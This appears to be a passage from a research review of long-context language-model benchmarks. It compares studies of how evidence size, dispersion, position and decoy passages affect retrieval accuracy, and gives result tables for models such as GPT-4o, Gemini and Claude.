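The same check probably removed some of the questions that would have shown the largest effect. Suppose an answer needs four facts scattered over 200,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only three. Gemini 3.7 Flash would fail to answer, and the check would remove the question. It also removed questions that are hard even with all the evidence. The remaining questions are those whose evidence Gemini 2.5 Pro could find and Gemini 3.7 Flash could use, which helps explain an average score of 85%. SciTrek's own tests had no such filter and gave much lower scores, though they used older models.

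The evidence in HotpotQA, which makes up a quarter of LURCH, is the original short input, which other researchers lengthened by appending full Wikipedia articles. The position of the evidence therefore reflects how they assembled the input, not where a writer placed the facts.

### A larger gold passage is easier to find

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by keeping the question fixed and changing one thing. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the gold evidence. They took questions about biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics and prepared three nested versions of the evidence for each. The small version has just enough to answer the question, the medium one adds an explanation or context, and the large one adds still more.

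They placed one version at different points among irrelevant documents on related topics, about 20,000 tokens in all, and tested seven models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the biomedical questions for three of them, averaged over all positions:

| Model | Small evidence | Large evidence | Small evidence, nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 92 | 98 |
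| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48 | 73 | 96 |

All three could answer from the small version when it was the only text, so the other documents caused the losses in the first column. Position also mattered more when the evidence was small. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the small version came first and 33% when it was near the end. With the large version, its score fell from 84% to 65%. Larger evidence still had an advantage on the mathematics questions when Bianchi and colleagues increased the irrelevant text to about 75,000 tokens.

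In LURCH, more evidence goes with lower scores, which looks like the opposite of this result, but the two studies vary different things. Bianchi and colleagues add text that a model doesn't need, which makes the right place easier to notice. In LURCH, a larger scope often means that a question needs more facts. But LURCH's scope measure doesn't separate needed facts from extra text, because a whole table counts as evidence even if the answer uses one cell. That may be why Gemini 3.8 Flash, unlike the other three models, scored slightly higher on questions with larger scope.

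Size may not be the cause in the 2025 experiment either. One biomedical question is about the location of the genetic variant rs12255438. The small version of the evidence mentions the variant and the answer once each. The large version adds a database query and its results, which mention the variant several more times and repeat the answer, so a model searching for "rs12255438" has more chances to find it. Bianchi and colleagues also point out that larger evidence takes up a larger share of the input, and they didn't control for that.

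### Moving the same evidence apart

The cleanest test of dispersion changes only the gaps between pieces of evidence and keeps the question, the evidence and the length fixed. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. One of its tasks gives a model a table of people, about 32,000 tokens long, and asks for everyone from a certain country. The researchers arranged the ten matching rows in 16 ways, from all together to evenly spread over the table, and varied where the first one appeared.

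The table shows the percentage of the ten rows that five models returned. The gaps are calculated from the researchers' formula.

| Model | No gap | About 240 tokens between rows | About 3,600 tokens between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 84.5 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 77 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95 | 39 | 42.5 |

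For every model here except Gemini 1.5 Flash, most or all of the loss came with the first small gap, of 240 tokens. That is about half a page, and its dispersion under LURCH's formula would be only about 0.07. Making the gaps 15 times wider caused little further loss. When the ten rows were together, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned at least 96% of them wherever the block was in the table.

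Interruptions between the matching rows describe what went wrong better than distance does. If ten matching rows form a block, a model that has found one can carry on copying. If other rows interrupt them, it has to find each match separately and keep going after a long run of rows that don't match. The evidence for this is limited, since Tian and colleagues wrote only 15 to 20 examples for each task. On a programming task, scores rose and fell by 20 to 30 points as the gaps grew, with no clear pattern.

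*Needle Threading* (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash up to 25 keys and asked it to report the value stored with each. The model did equally well whether the keys were clustered or scattered at random. This result probably differs from Tian and colleagues' because the model was given every key in advance and could look each one up directly, whereas their model wasn't told which rows to look for.

### Distance or position

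Moving two passages apart usually moves at least one of them to a position in the input where models use it better or worse. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) compared adjacent and separated evidence among 20 documents, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and another older model generally did better when the evidence was adjacent. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) inserted up to five irrelevant documents between those containing the evidence. Accuracy generally fell as they added more, though much less for models they had trained on multi-hop questions.

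But Huang and colleagues always kept the last gold document at the end of the input. Every document they inserted pushed the earlier gold documents back towards the middle, so the lost-in-the-middle effect may account for part of the apparent effect of distance. *Lost-in-Distance* (2024) also reports lower scores as related facts move apart in descriptions of networks, and tries to separate the two effects by modelling both.

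Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, separated the effects of distance and position more directly. They divided 18 documents, two of which held the evidence, into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each. When both evidence documents were in the same part, increasing the distance between them from one position to five typically changed accuracy by no more than about three points. Moving the pair to another part could change accuracy by far more. Ministral 8B lost 14.75 points when the pair moved from the beginning to the end.

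They also split the pair between parts. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 14B on questions about Wikipedia documents:

| Where the two gold documents are | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 35.67 |
| Both in the middle | 28.15 |
| Both at the end | 27.61 |
| Beginning and middle, 6 positions apart | 30.12 |
| Beginning and end, 12 positions apart | 29.12 |
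| Middle and end, 6 positions apart | 27.66 |

Doubling the distance between the two documents, from beginning and middle to beginning and end, lowered accuracy by one point. Accuracy was still higher for this widest pair than for the closer pair in the middle and end. Zhang and colleagues call this a "weakest link" effect, in which accuracy falls to the level of the worse-placed document. In these figures, it falls most of the way to that level.

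A model usually needs both documents to answer, which is probably why the harder one to find limits accuracy. When the researchers told the models which two documents held the answer, accuracy on the Wikipedia questions with both documents at the end rose by about 5 to 11 points. This suggests that the models had trouble finding the evidence, though the hint also let them ignore the other 16 documents. All the main tests used models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A small reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two that held the answer.

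In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) used much longer texts and somewhat newer models. They filled each model's context window with Balzac's fiction and inserted ten invented facts in nine patterns, some clustered and some spread out. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did well with every pattern. GPT-5 mini reported all ten facts when most were near the two ends of the text and none when they were clustered in the centre.

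The researchers describe a collapse when evidence is dispersed, but the facts GPT-5 mini missed were close together. Claude Haiku 4.5's results support their claim slightly more. It got at most 20% of the inference questions right when the facts were at the two ends, although it often got none right when they were in the centre. There was only one quiz for each pattern and prompt, and a model answered all its questions in a single response. The ten misses are therefore not independent, and one bad response could have produced them all.

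### What lies between the passages

Two passages can be far apart in meaning as well as in position. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) has 186 questions that need several pages of the same document. Accuracy was 72.4% when the evidence pages were similar in meaning and 34.8% when they were not. Like LURCH's, this comparison is between different questions, but the gap is far larger than any LURCH found for position. The result also fits NoLiMa, where models had trouble finding a sentence that shared no words with the question.

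The text around the evidence can matter even more. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 128,000 tokens of random strings of letters and asked for the one run of five in alphabetical order. They then planted eight decoys, runs that would be in order except that two neighbouring strings had swapped places. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the models' reasoning set to high:

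| Model | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys next to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 2 | 64 |

The evidence is a single run of five strings in all three columns, so its dispersion is always 0. Only the decoys moved, yet Claude Opus 4.6 went from almost always right to almost always wrong. Jain and Velingker suggest that a model can easily spot a cluster of nearly sorted strings and compare the candidates there, but when the decoys are scattered, it has to find and check each one separately.

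The models could use at most 16,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer, and running out was the main cause of failure. The 1% score may therefore reflect that limit as much as reading ability. In a version built from the words of real documents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49% with scattered decoys and 93% with clustered ones, a large gap but much smaller than the one between 1% and 98%.

A contract with eight near-identical liability clauses resembles this test more than it resembles any test that varies the distance between two facts. LURCH has no measure of such near-identical passages. No LURCH scores were found for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, nor were any experiments that test these models by moving the same evidence farther apart.
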